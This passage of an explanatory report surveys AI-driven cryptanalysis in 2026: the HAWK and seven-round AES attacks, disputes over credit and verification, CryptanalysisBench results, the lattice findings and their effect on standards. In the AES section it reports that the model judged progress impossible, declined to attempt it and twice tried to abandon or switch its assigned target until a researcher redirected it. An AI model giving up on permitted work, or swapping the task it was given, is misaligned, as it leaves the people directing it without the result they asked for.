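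### Proposed standards for AI-made claims

In the mailing-list discussion of the HAWK attack, Saarinen called for AI-assisted results to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target. According to Qtonic Quantum, he wanted outsiders to be able to check claims with little effort. In his August slides, Saarinen predicts that conferences that already require working code will also require machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a key contribution. He notes that Lean's tools for some of cryptography's standard arguments are still developing.

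The HAWK paper would easily meet that standard. Either the Lean theorem or the complete attack on a toy cipher would be enough for the AES paper to meet it, but neither establishes whether the full attack is 200 times faster. A useful standard would also require the proof or demonstration to support the main claim, which a human expert would have to judge.

Apon wanted the community to agree on standard rules for judging AI-generated attacks. According to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter, the reasoning was that without such rules, there would be more claims than people could agree on, and nobody has the resources to run a separate verifier for each one. Shared rules would spread that work if most cryptographers accepted the same kinds of evidence. The newsletter gives no details of what the rules would contain.

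Nasr and Carlini want to formalise the techniques that cryptanalysts use, so that software could check an attack without running it. They estimate that this would have let them produce their paper ten times faster. Such a system could catch errors in the logic and the operation counts, which took up much of their time. It would still have to assume that wrong guesses behave randomly, because nobody knows how to prove it. A checked attack would then be shown to be correct under stated assumptions, which is not true of most published attacks on reduced ciphers today.

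Ivezic proposes an easier step, which is to end every cryptanalytic note that circulates before peer review with two sections, one on who found what and the other on who checked each claim, with what tools and how thoroughly. He takes the idea from a note on Simon's algorithm by Michael David Gardiner, who described his own main contribution as "Checked carefully, but not adversarially and not by a second person." Nasr and Carlini similarly list what their Lean theorem leaves out. If they had put that list beside the claim in their overview, readers would have known from the start how much the theorem supports.

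## How much of the work was the model's

Anthropic says that Claude Mythos achieved both results "mostly autonomously". Frank Denis calls the model a tool that two researchers used. These descriptions are easier to reconcile if the research is divided into choosing the problem, finding a direction, taking the decisive step, checking the result and writing it up. In both projects, people chose the problem and the model took the decisive step. The projects differed in who did the other parts.

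| | HAWK | Seven-round AES-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anthropic's researchers | An Anthropic researcher, who also stopped the model from switching to another cipher |
| Finding a direction | The model, building on published attacks | The researcher insisted on seven rounds and a new idea, and the model chose the method |
| Decisive step | The model | The model |
| Checking | The model, the authors and HAWK's designers | The model, running tests that the authors designed |
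| Writing up | The authors, with some AI help | The authors |

### The HAWK project

The person who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. Anthropic says this person mostly advised the model on managing the project, such as how to keep track of its ideas and which software libraries to use to check its calculations.

Several copies of the model worked together, starting with a long review of the published research. One copy rejected the idea behind the attack as infeasible. Another had started on the same idea and found a way to make it work. The two exchanged messages until they agreed that they had an attack.

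*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a commentary on a website about quantum security, remarks that human research groups lose promising ideas this way all the time. The second copy rescued this one, as a well-informed colleague would have. The operator probably could not have done so, because judging whether the idea was feasible took specialist knowledge.

Anthropic calls this work "semi-autonomous". Straznickas and Weis write that most of the mathematical discoveries in their paper were "AI-assisted", and that their own part was mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work". "AI-assisted" could describe a model that tidies up a proof or one that finds the whole attack. In its post, Anthropic credits Mythos with discovering the hidden symmetry, which supports the stronger reading. But the company quotes none of the operator's messages there, so outsiders have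 to rely on the company's account of how little technical guidance the model got.

### The AES project

Anthropic published the researcher's main messages from the AES work uncorrected. In the early runs, Claude judged progress impossible. The researcher then wrote that models tend to think this and so don't try, and that they need a good amount of prompting. Claude rewrote its instructions to ask for new ideas and found some that would help against six rounds, and the researcher asked why it didn't attack seven.

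Anthropic counts "three substantive prompts" over the next three days. A few hours in, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks. The next morning the model proposed moving to a different cipher, and the researcher refused because the aim was a publishable result on AES. That night the team repeated that it wanted hard findings, not easy ones. The central idea, the Möbius Bridge, came at least a day later.

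Including the two earlier ones, there were five messages, and none contains any cryptography. A thesis supervisor who gave a student only this much help would have little claim to the idea. But the messages did set the cipher, the number of rounds and the standard the result had to meet. Nasr and Carlini write that a language model discovered their improvements "completely autonomously". That is a fair description of the ideas but a poor one of the project as a whole, because the model tried to abandon it twice.

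Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) covers the run in which the idea first appeared. The model's brief was to invent an entirely new kind of attack on six rounds. Other runs had already tried about 200 variants of known six-round attacks, and none improved on the best published one. This run instead produced an idea that improved an old kind of attack on seven rounds, so the brief can hardly have pointed the model to the weak spot it found.

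The model rewrote this document from the raw transcript for clarity, keeping every action but summarising the programs it ran and their output. People edited only the abstract. Such a rewrite could easily make a search look more orderly than it was. The document also covers only one run, and many later runs refined the idea.

### What each result cost

Each attack took roughly $100,000 of model usage. The model had produced a billion output tokens by the time the AES attack reached its published form. A token is a word or part of a word, so that is as much text as several thousand long novels.

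The $100,000 doesn't include the researchers' salaries, the hundreds of hours people spent on validation, or the work of building the AES project's harness, the software that let the model run experiments and keep working between messages. Anthropic doesn't say whether the figure includes the early AES runs that ended in refusals.

Some accounts mix up details of the two projects. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, wrote on the day of the announcement that Mythos had worked for 60 hours in total and that people had mainly encouraged it not to give up. Mythos spent the 60 hours on HAWK, but the encouragement came during the AES project, where the search took about a week.

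### Pushing, steering and using a tool

Matthew Green writes on Cryptography Engineering that Anthropic's team appears to have just told the model to get results and kept it working until it did. The AES messages support his account, and he is right that no large group of specialists tuned the model for the task. But his description leaves out the harness, and it fits HAWK less well because Anthropic reports no similar struggle there.

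Green concludes that models can now understand published attacks, combine them into new ones and extend them without detailed human help. He finds this very impressive but not yet superintelligent. In his own research, he has found models helpful up to some point and then suddenly clueless. The AES refusals were a different weakness, since the model could do the work but misjudged whether it was worth attempting.

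*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* is less critical of the refusals and calls the model's pessimism correct. That is half right, because the attacks existed but were not easy to find, as the billion tokens show. The same commentary argues that the set-up made the difference, "rather than raw intelligence". The set-up clearly mattered, since the same model gave up under one set of instructions and succeeded under another. Showing that it mattered more than the model's ability would require testing a weaker model with the same set-up, and nobody has published such a test on these two problems.

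By contrast, Markku-Juhani Saarinen's test of the Guessing Game took a few hundred prompts. In his August slides, he complains that OpenAI and Anthropic make research sound like a matter of single prompts that tell a model to solve a conjecture and not give up. He says nobody can reliably get very advanced work that way, and that the user has to drive the process by asking for code, tests and so on.

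The counts of five messages and a few hundred can't be compared directly. Saarinen used other models and wanted to implement somebody else's algorithm faithfully, which gives a model less room to go off course. He also did himself some of the work that Anthropic's copies of Mythos did for each other. When one copy rejected the right idea for HAWK, another corrected it, whereas Saarinen would have had to notice the mistake himself or ask a second model. A low count of human prompts shows that people did little steering, but the work may still have needed a lot of it.

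There is also a counterexample from outside Anthropic. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, Hengyi Luo said GPT-5.6 produced the weaker July attack on HAWK with minimal human guidance. So at least two companies' models have done advanced cryptanalysis without constant steering. This doesn't refute Saarinen's word "reliably", because a few successes can't show how often the approach fails.

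In *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, Denis writes that the model did substantial work, but that Nasr and Carlini are responsible for the result because they, not the model, decided to study AES and to publish. This is correct, and the model's attempt to switch ciphers supports it more strongly than his own argument does. But the word "tool" understates the role of a model that, by Nasr and Carlini's own account, supplied the central technique, the optimisations and the arguments for why the attack is correct.

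Denis also says that such a model is useful when "experienced people" choose the problem and check the claims. Nasr and Carlini have long records in security research, but Anthropic says they are not experts in cryptography, and the HAWK operator didn't know lattices. Neither project needed a specialist to direct it, but Anthropic later consulted specialists to find out whether the results were right and whose earlier ideas they used.

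### Direction and the final step

Léo Ducas credits the model with less of the work. He believes the HAWK attack built on ideas that Daan van Gent and others were already exploring. "The harder part is finding the right direction in the first place," he told Leiden University, while the final step is often easier because the researcher knows where to go.

For HAWK, the direction of the attack came largely from people. Van Gent and Pulles had shown in 2025 how useful a hidden symmetry would be to an attacker, and once the attack has found one, it follows their method. But their paper was one of several published leads, and Ling's group, Luo, and Mureau and Pellet-Mary, who all worked on HAWK in the same summer, followed others. As far as the published account shows, Mythos chose this lead without being told to.

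Leiden University says the human result from later that week, probably the Bordeaux attack, illustrates Ducas's point. It is a poor illustration because Mureau and Pellet-Mary took a different approach, so their work doesn't show that the last step in van Gent's approach was easy.

Ducas was talking only about HAWK, and his remark fits AES less well. Mythos started from the 2013 attack, but no earlier paper had proposed removing this particular guess. A person chose seven-round AES as the target, and the model found both the direction to pursue and the final step.

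### Whether AI has beaten humans

Cong Ling made the strongest claim. In a 30 July message to NIST's mailing list, which Saarinen reproduces, he called this a historic moment because "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". He concluded from his own group's experience that humans can make mistakes and are slower than AI. He also imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every human-designed cryptosystem, and announced an era of "Post-AI Cryptography".

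Ling is right about the ranking on HAWK, where Mythos's attack is stronger than any that people have published, with or without other models. But HAWK is only one scheme, and on AES, four academics posted a closely related idea a day after Anthropic did. Two results that Anthropic selected from its own work can't establish how Mythos compares with human cryptographers across the whole field. They are even weaker evidence for Ling's worst case, because neither attack breaks anything in use.

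His comparison of speed also needs some adjustment, because the model started its 60 hours on HAWK with finished research, including the 2025 paper by van Gent and Pulles, while the human total includes the years it took to produce that research. A fairer comparison starts in mid-2025, when specialists had the same papers. They had about a year and didn't find the attack, so the model was still much faster, though by less than a comparison with HAWK's whole history suggests.

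In both projects, the model dismissed something that turned out to be possible. Another copy of the model corrected this mistake on HAWK, and a person corrected it on AES.

Anthropic claims that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The decisive step in each attack arguably meets that standard, since top experts had missed both. But a top expert on lattices would also have known whose work the HAWK attack drew on, and Anthropic needed HAWK's designers to identify it.

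### Who gets the credit

The Cryptology ePrint Archive lists only Straznickas and Weis as authors for the HAWK paper. Nasr and Carlini are the only authors listed on the AES paper, although they write in the acknowledgements that Claude Mythos Preview produced the technical results, a contribution that would normally make a person an author.

A paper's listed authors are credited with its ideas and are responsible for its mistakes. A model can't take responsibility, so it makes sense for people to sign, but the list of authors then no longer shows where the ideas came from. Nasr and Carlini explain this in their abstract, and they admit that an arrangement in which people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable". The HAWK paper has only a short disclosure just before the references, and it doesn't name the model.

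Luo's case was less clear. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, the draft was anonymous and did not mention GPT-5.6. The model's role and the name of Luo, an expert on HAWK, emerged only in a message to the mailing list.

AI-assisted work also makes it harder to credit earlier researchers. Straznickas and Weis, who had help from HAWK's designers with attribution, don't explain why. It is probably because people who build on a paper usually remember reading it, while a model may reproduce an idea from its training data without any record of the source, and an operator from outside the field won't recognise it. HAWK's designers could recognise such ideas because some of them had written the relevant papers.

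Expert readers don't always catch such gaps. Six specialists commented on a draft of the AES paper, yet the published version doesn't cite the work from the 2000s on the property behind the Möbius Bridge. The omission is a small example of a concern Ducas raised with Leiden University. He said that mathematics needs constant maintenance (classifying, unifying and comparing results) and that AI has not inherited the culture of doing this diligently.

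Green asks who should get credit for results like these and leaves the question open, but for HAWK the published record supports a fairly specific answer. Van Gent and Pulles showed how useful a hidden symmetry would be, and Ducas supplied the basic search method. Mythos found a practical way to obtain one. Straznickas and Weis directed the work, checked it and put their names to it.

### The missing failures

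*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* states that a publishable cryptanalytic result now takes about $100,000 and a week. Those figures are for two successful searches. The average cost per result also depends on how many searches failed, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Suppose Anthropic had tried 20 algorithms at $100,000 each and counted only the two attacks it has written up in full as successes. Its success rate would be 10%, and each success would have cost $1 million. If it had tried only the seven algorithms that its post names, the rate would be about 29% and the cost $350,000. Anthropic has published nothing that rules out either case.

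The model made some progress on all seven algorithms: HAWK, AES, the ciphers LEA, Serpent and Salsa20, and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. The gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than a factor of ten. Anthropic names no algorithm on which the model found nothing. The roughly 200 failed variants on six-round AES don't count as an example, because they were steps within one project.

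To work out a success rate, outsiders would need a list of every scheme on which Anthropic started a search, including those it gave up on. They would also need to know how much money and time and how many human messages each search took, and how many of the model's reported attacks failed when checked. Anthropic would also have to define success, preferably before starting, because a tenfold gain on a weakened cipher shouldn't count the same as an attack that ends a scheme's candidacy.

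On HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed an idea that another copy got to work, so luck may have played a part. Running the search ten times from the beginning would also show how large a part, and would cost about a million dollars. The runs would have to use a model that had never seen the published attack, which rules out any future model trained on the paper.

A fixed set of tasks avoids some of these problems, because the number of tasks is known. Anthropic built one, CryptanalysisBench, with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that Anthropic found the HAWK and AES weaknesses by testing Mythos on this benchmark. If so, the number of attempts would be known. But Anthropic describes two separate projects, and says it built the benchmark so that others could continue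 studying what models can do.

The benchmark has already produced some evidence on repeatability. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that two Claude models independently broke the full version of SpoC, an encryption design that never became a deployed standard. But even a complete set of scores would be a poor guide to a search like the one on AES, where a researcher changed the target and the instructions along the way and kept paying until the search produced a result.

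## Whether AI threatens public-key schemes more than symmetric ciphers

The day after Anthropic published the two attacks, Matthew Green predicted that AI would make more progress against public-key schemes than against symmetric ciphers. Two days later, Aumasson quoted him with approval and added reasons of his own. The July results seemed to support their view, since HAWK lost about half its bits of security and the full AES lost none. But two results are a small sample, and much more evidence was available by early December.

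### The argument from structure

A public-key scheme depends on a calculation that anyone can do but only the holder of the secret key can undo. RSA, for example, relies on multiplication. Anyone can multiply the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233. Finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and with primes of several hundred digits it takes too long for any ordinary computer. Green points out that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, involving factoring, elliptic curves, lattices and error-correcting codes. All of them have a lot of mathematical structure, because without it the key holder would have no shortcut either.

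An attacker may be able to use the same structure. For example, the number system that keeps HAWK's keys short also contains the change of sign that Mythos exploited. Green adds that too few people have worked on these problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. He says this even of RSA, and thinks it is especially true of codes and lattices.

A symmetric cipher needs no such shortcut, since the sender and receiver hold the same key. Its designers can choose steps that are quick to carry out but hard to untangle. Green compares their work to that of a farmer who drags a tractor into quicksand and then buries it in cement. He doubts that many more hours of intelligent effort will break such a cipher, though he allows that entirely new techniques might.

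This argument combines two explanations, structure and attention. AES has less usable structure than HAWK, but cryptanalysts have also studied it for 25 years, compared with about four for HAWK. Either difference could explain the July results. Results on a little-studied cipher with little usable structure, and on a well-studied problem with more of it, would help separate the two explanations.

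### Aumasson's prediction

Aumasson is confident that language models "won't break any of the established cryptographic schemes". Most of his reasons concern symmetric ciphers and hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short fingerprint.

He starts with the outer construction, such as the mode of operation, which is the set of rules for applying a cipher to a long message. He considers the established constructions secure, so an attacker has to target the core, which he argues has no mathematical structure to reason about. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is essentially a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs, which compare two strings bit by bit. Addition and XOR each destroy regularity that the other would preserve.

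That leaves mostly differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored so thoroughly that Aumasson doesn't expect a model to find an entirely new class of attack. Cryptanalysts also often find a statistical bias by running tests, without knowing exactly why it exists, and he thinks this makes a model's task harder. He also says the established designs have survived thousands of hours of attack, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished.

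The point about experiments is the weakest, because Mythos ran its own experiments throughout its work on AES. Confidence in outer constructions rests largely on security proofs, but Aumasson himself reports that language models found problems in most of the Eurocrypt 2026 proofs he asked them to check. The results may still hold despite those problems, and the proofs behind long-established modes have had far more readers than those in a new conference paper.

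His prediction about "any" established scheme would also include RSA and elliptic curves, but only one of his reasons, the long record of failed attacks, clearly applies to them. He also does not define a break. He calls the HAWK result a meaningful break although nobody can run it at full size, but for the hash functions SHA-3 and BLAKE3 he rules out a practical attack.

### LEA, Serpent and the smaller findings

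AES has more algebraic structure than Green's tractor comparison suggests, since the Möbius Bridge relies on the algebra in the cipher's substitution table. But that structure exists only within each round, and repeating the rounds hides it.

LEA is a better test of the argument. It is an ISO-standard cipher for small devices, built from additions, rotations and XORs, the same operations BLAKE3 uses. According to Anthropic, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, or about 17 gigabytes, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

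An hour at a billion operations a second is about 2^42 operations, so the attacker's work has fallen by more than 40 bits. That is roughly the proved reduction for HAWK-512, so the model made about as much progress on LEA, which has no obvious structure, as on HAWK, which has a lot. On AES, which has had far more scrutiny than LEA, it gained only eight to ten bits. This suggests that how much scrutiny an algorithm has had matters at least as much as its structure.

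The attack on Serpent, a finalist in the AES competition, is also practical, but it covers only 6 of the cipher's 32 rounds. It extends published work that needed more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Other gains were much smaller.

| Scheme | Type | What the attack covers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | Public-key | Full scheme | At least 42 bits |
| AES-128 | Symmetric | 7 of 10 rounds | 8 to 10 bits |
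| LEA | Symmetric | 13 of 24 rounds | From infeasible to under an hour |
| Serpent | Symmetric | 6 of 32 rounds | From infeasible to practical |
| Salsa20 | Symmetric | Not stated | Less than tenfold |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | Not stated | Less than tenfold |
| Poseidon | Hash function with algebraic structure | Not stated | Less than tenfold |

A tenfold gain is only a little over three bits. Green and Aumasson would expect the results on Salsa20 and SHA-1, but not the one on Poseidon. Aumasson names Poseidon as an exception to his rule because it has algebraic structure, which should have made it an easier target. However, all these findings are preliminary, and Anthropic gives costs only for the work on HAWK and AES. The model may have spent less time on Poseidon.

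The public-key and symmetric attacks therefore differ in their effect on the real scheme, not in the size of the gain. LEA lost none of its 11-round margin, because earlier researchers had already published theoretical attacks on 13 rounds. Attacks on a cipher also get harder very quickly as the number of rounds grows. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) puts the best earlier attack on six rounds of AES at about 2^40 operations, compared with 2^100 for seven. In public-key schemes, the nearest equivalent to spare rounds is a larger key, and HAWK's designers had kept its keys small to make it competitive.

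### CryptanalysisBench

The table covers only findings that Anthropic chose to report. The benchmark that Anthropic researchers built with academics, also published in July, offers a broader sample. Of its 191 tasks, 127 concern symmetric ciphers and hash functions and 64 concern public-key schemes. Most of the tasks involve losing candidates from four NIST competitions.

In each task, the model gets a scheme's source code and must write a program that wins a precisely defined game, such as recovering a hidden key. The benchmark runs the program against fresh secrets, so no person has to judge the answer. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues knew of no attack fast enough to qualify for Tier 1. Each Tier 2 scheme appears at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains problems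 such as seven-round AES, for which the best known attacks are too slow to run.

The five models tested included Claude Mythos 5, which is newer than the model behind the July attacks. Success in either of two runs was enough to count.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easiest version | Tier 2, hardest weakened version | Tier 2, full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
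| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 14% | 9% | 4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 22% | 7% | 6% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 19% | 9% | 7% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 36% | 17% | 9% | 61 |

Together the models broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Ten of those attacks exploit bugs in the submitted code, and two exploit gaps in a specification. The other two, on SpoC and KINDI, exploit flaws in the design itself that no one had reported before.

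SpoC is a symmetric scheme and KINDI a public-key one, so counting the attacks doesn't show which type is more threatened. Neither attack tests the argument about structure. SpoC's flaw is in its mode, which mishandles empty messages, not in its scrambling core. KINDI's designers left out a standard check because they relied on a faulty proof that it was unnecessary. Both attacks weaken the case for Aumasson's trust in outer constructions, although neither scheme is established in his sense.

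The results on weakened versions are mixed. Mythos 5 found genuine attacks on about eight of the hardest ones. Of the six that Fluri and colleagues list, five are ciphers or hash functions, and the sixth, Gravity-SPHINCS, is a signature scheme built from hash functions. None of the six relies on the kind of mathematics that worries Green. But FSB, a hash function based on a problem about error-correcting codes, was the only scheme that most models broke by genuine cryptanalysis at every weakened level.

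All five models failed to break three Tier 1 schemes, SIKE, WalnutDSA and Compact-LWE. All three are public-key schemes whose known attacks take a lot of work to implement. More generally, the models usually recognised the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program. A short benchmark run may therefore underestimate what a model could do to a structured scheme in 60 hours, the time Mythos spent on HAWK.

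These results can show that a model is able to find a weakness and turn it into a working attack without help. They can't show which type of scheme AI threatens more, because the weakened versions are not equally hard. Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose most of these versions, aiming at three ranges of difficulty, and sometimes accidentally introduced a weakness that the original scheme doesn't have. Eight or nine of each model's successes came from such weaknesses. The benchmark also counts only attacks that run, which excludes results like the one on seven-round AES.

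Models may also remember attacks from their training data, which makes Tier 1 hard to interpret. As a control, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Four of the six models in that experiment broke AIMer in at least one of the easier settings. No model succeeded in the two hardest settings or reproduced the published paper's main method.

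The scores are also already dated. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work, and companies have since released stronger models.

### Records on McEliece challenges

McEliece, a public-key encryption scheme from 1978, is based on a structured problem with a long history. Its secret key is an error-correcting code that the holder can decode quickly, and its public key is a scrambled version of that code. ISO standardised a modern form, Classic McEliece, in 2026.

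In August, Saarinen announced that he had solved five McEliece challenges set by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates. He used an extension of a recent attack, which he had found through experiments with AI models. When the contest closed in May 2024, the highest challenge anyone had solved was TII-83. Saarinen solved TII-129, 213, 240, 246 and 252, and estimates that these solutions would have earned $50,000 in prizes.

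The numbers in the names TII-129 and TII-252 are exponents for a brute-force search for the key. TII-252 therefore does not have 252 bits of security against a better attack, and breaking it is less alarming than the number suggests. Saarinen recovered its key in about six minutes on a laptop, whereas TII-129 took four and a half hours on a server.

His method works only for particular parameter choices, and he says the records are no evidence against Classic McEliece. He also lists several other recent attacks on the structure of McEliece keys, and says most would take more than 2^256 operations against the standardised version. The possible exception is an attack conjectured to run in far less than exponential time. Saarinen had found no convincing evidence that it works on Classic McEliece, and none that clearly refutes it.

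McEliece supports the claim that attackers can exploit structure, since a favourable choice of parameters turns an infeasible problem into one that takes a few minutes to solve. It also shows that a structured problem can still have undiscovered attacks after long study. But the AI-assisted part extended an already published attack and did not affect the standard.

### The lattice results of November 2026

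A much more important test came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results and that Anthropic released Lean-checked proofs. One paper gives a new quantum attack on the type of problem that protects ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on a secret key. The other three support the security of lattice schemes.

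Both standards use structured lattices, which are built from a few blocks that follow the same algebraic rules. This makes keys shorter and calculations faster than with unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had made essentially no use of the structure, so both types were equally hard to break with them.

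The new algorithm does use the structure, and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. Suppose one attack takes 2^(n/4) operations and another takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 256, both take 2^64 operations. At n = 1,024, the exponential attack takes 2^256 and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2^100.

The attack's advantage appears as the blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep them at a fixed size of 256 and gain security by using more of them. The computation the attack needs also rises very steeply with the number of blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, had access to the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks on the same standards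 need vastly less computation. By the academic test that HAWK failed, both standards remain unbroken.

Some early readers thought the damage was worse. Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, nobody could any longer consider the structured problems hard for a quantum computer. In a later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed for additional blocks. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

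Others were calmer. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) described the mathematics behind the standards as only slightly weaker. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. This is compatible with Aaronson's first comment, because he was discussing how the problems behave at very large sizes and NIST was discussing the sizes people use. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

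Anthropic reported that the model found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and this is the most informative result for the argument about structure. CIRG regards the papers as meaningful evidence that mainstream schemes based on unstructured lattices are secure. The same research therefore produced a much better attack on structured lattices and more confidence in unstructured ones. Because structure is the main difference between the two, this comparison is much closer to a controlled experiment than any between HAWK and AES. HAWK's flaw doesn't apply to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but the new attack, like the one on HAWK, is on lattices over power-of-two number systems.

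Anthropic found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice schemes, but CIRG mentions separate non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) warns against confusing these unpublished findings with the lattice results.

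On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms or said how serious the weaknesses are.

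The schemes at risk are probably public-key ones. The official advice is to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces key agreement and signature methods and would do little for a weak symmetric cipher. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording of National Security Agency (NSA) guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier heard the same about one of these curves, P-256, from a source he considers reliable, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in their own sense. None of this has been confirmed.

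If Valsorda is right, the weakness is in a structured problem that cryptographers have studied for about four decades. Such a weakness would support Green's forecast more strongly than the attack on HAWK does, because lack of attention could hardly explain it. If the loss of security were large enough, it would also count against Aumasson's claim about "any" established scheme. The lattice results don't refute that claim, since ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain unbroken, and the attack on HAWK doesn't either, because HAWK never became a standard.

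Aumasson's narrower forecast about symmetric cryptography still stands. Nobody has published an AI-made attack on full-strength AES, ChaCha, SHA-3 or BLAKE3, and Meta's December work on the AES-based cipher AEGIS-128L applied only to a weakened version. Neither Aumasson nor Green appears to have published a revised view since July.

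## What the results mean for standards, publication and disclosure

Anthropic described the July attacks as "cryptography research working as intended". It could safely publish both in full because nobody was using HAWK yet and the AES attack was impractical. By December the company was consulting the US government on how much to reveal about weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Cryptographers were asking whether NIST's reviewers should have caught HAWK's weakness sooner, and who would read all the papers AI models can now help produce.

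### Did NIST's process work?

NIST runs its competitions in public so that outsiders can find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, as happened with HAWK. NIST had just asked for more work on the problem that turned out to be weak, and no user had to change anything when the designers withdrew.

The objection is that the flaw came to light late and from an unexpected source, a company testing its own model. Anthropic points out that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years (nearly three, by NIST's dates). NIST then promoted it with the flaw still undiscovered.

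HAWK's security would probably have come into question that summer anyway, because Luo and the Bordeaux researchers had their own, weaker attacks. But those attacks removed only about a third as many bits of security as Anthropic's. If they had been the only ones, the designers might have proposed somewhat larger keys, and NIST might have standardised a repaired HAWK that still had most of the weakness. That possibility is a stronger reason to criticise the process than how late the weakness was found.

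A scheme's survival of a NIST round shows only that nobody published a serious attack on it, not how many people looked for one. NIST relies largely on volunteers, who choose the schemes that interest them, whereas anyone with enough money can use a model to search for attacks on a neglected scheme. At the price of the HAWK project, one search on each of the eight remaining candidates would cost about $800,000, and people would still have to check the results. Searches that found nothing would be weak evidence of security, but NIST would at least know how much effort had gone into each scheme.

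Anthropic expects AI review of specifications to become a powerful tool for standards, and says it has begun auditing other schemes. NIST doesn't appear to have announced an AI review of the eight candidates. Its statement of 3 December is mainly about cryptography already in use. NIST writes that AI is providing "ever more capable analytic tools", and that this makes it urgent to reconsider older projections. Soghoian says these projections estimate how long encryption will remain adequate if a quantum computer could break it, and that NIST plans to retire such encryption on a faster timetable.

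### A good moment for AI to arrive

Matthew Green thinks AI could hardly have become a powerful way to test post-quantum schemes at a better time, because the world is still adopting them to replace RSA and elliptic curves. In the best case, he expects cryptographers to gain real confidence in the hard problems they have chosen. He thinks the timing is good unless AI undermines all the known hard problems, which would leave nothing to move to.

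So far the evidence mostly supports him. ML-KEM and ML-DSA withstood Anthropic's November work on lattices, and the unpublished weaknesses announced in December don't affect them. The replacement is also well under way in places. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

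Valsorda writes that the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA is nowhere near as widely available as post-quantum key agreement. A system that adds ML-DSA is also still open to forged signatures as long as it accepts any vulnerable old key. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 for key agreement in the most important systems and 2031 for signatures.

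HAWK would have been a compact option for signatures. Its withdrawal leaves fewer alternatives but doesn't delay the move to post-quantum cryptography, because NIST would not have finished standardising HAWK for years. Valsorda notes that the NSA's rules for national security systems allow only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, and both rest on structured lattices. The November results make the eight remaining candidates, none of which uses lattices, more valuable as a fallback. They also make a thorough attempt to break those candidates more worthwhile.

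Soghoian fears that rushing the upgrade will do damage, because it can take down important systems. He compares the rush to the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

### Using AI to check proofs

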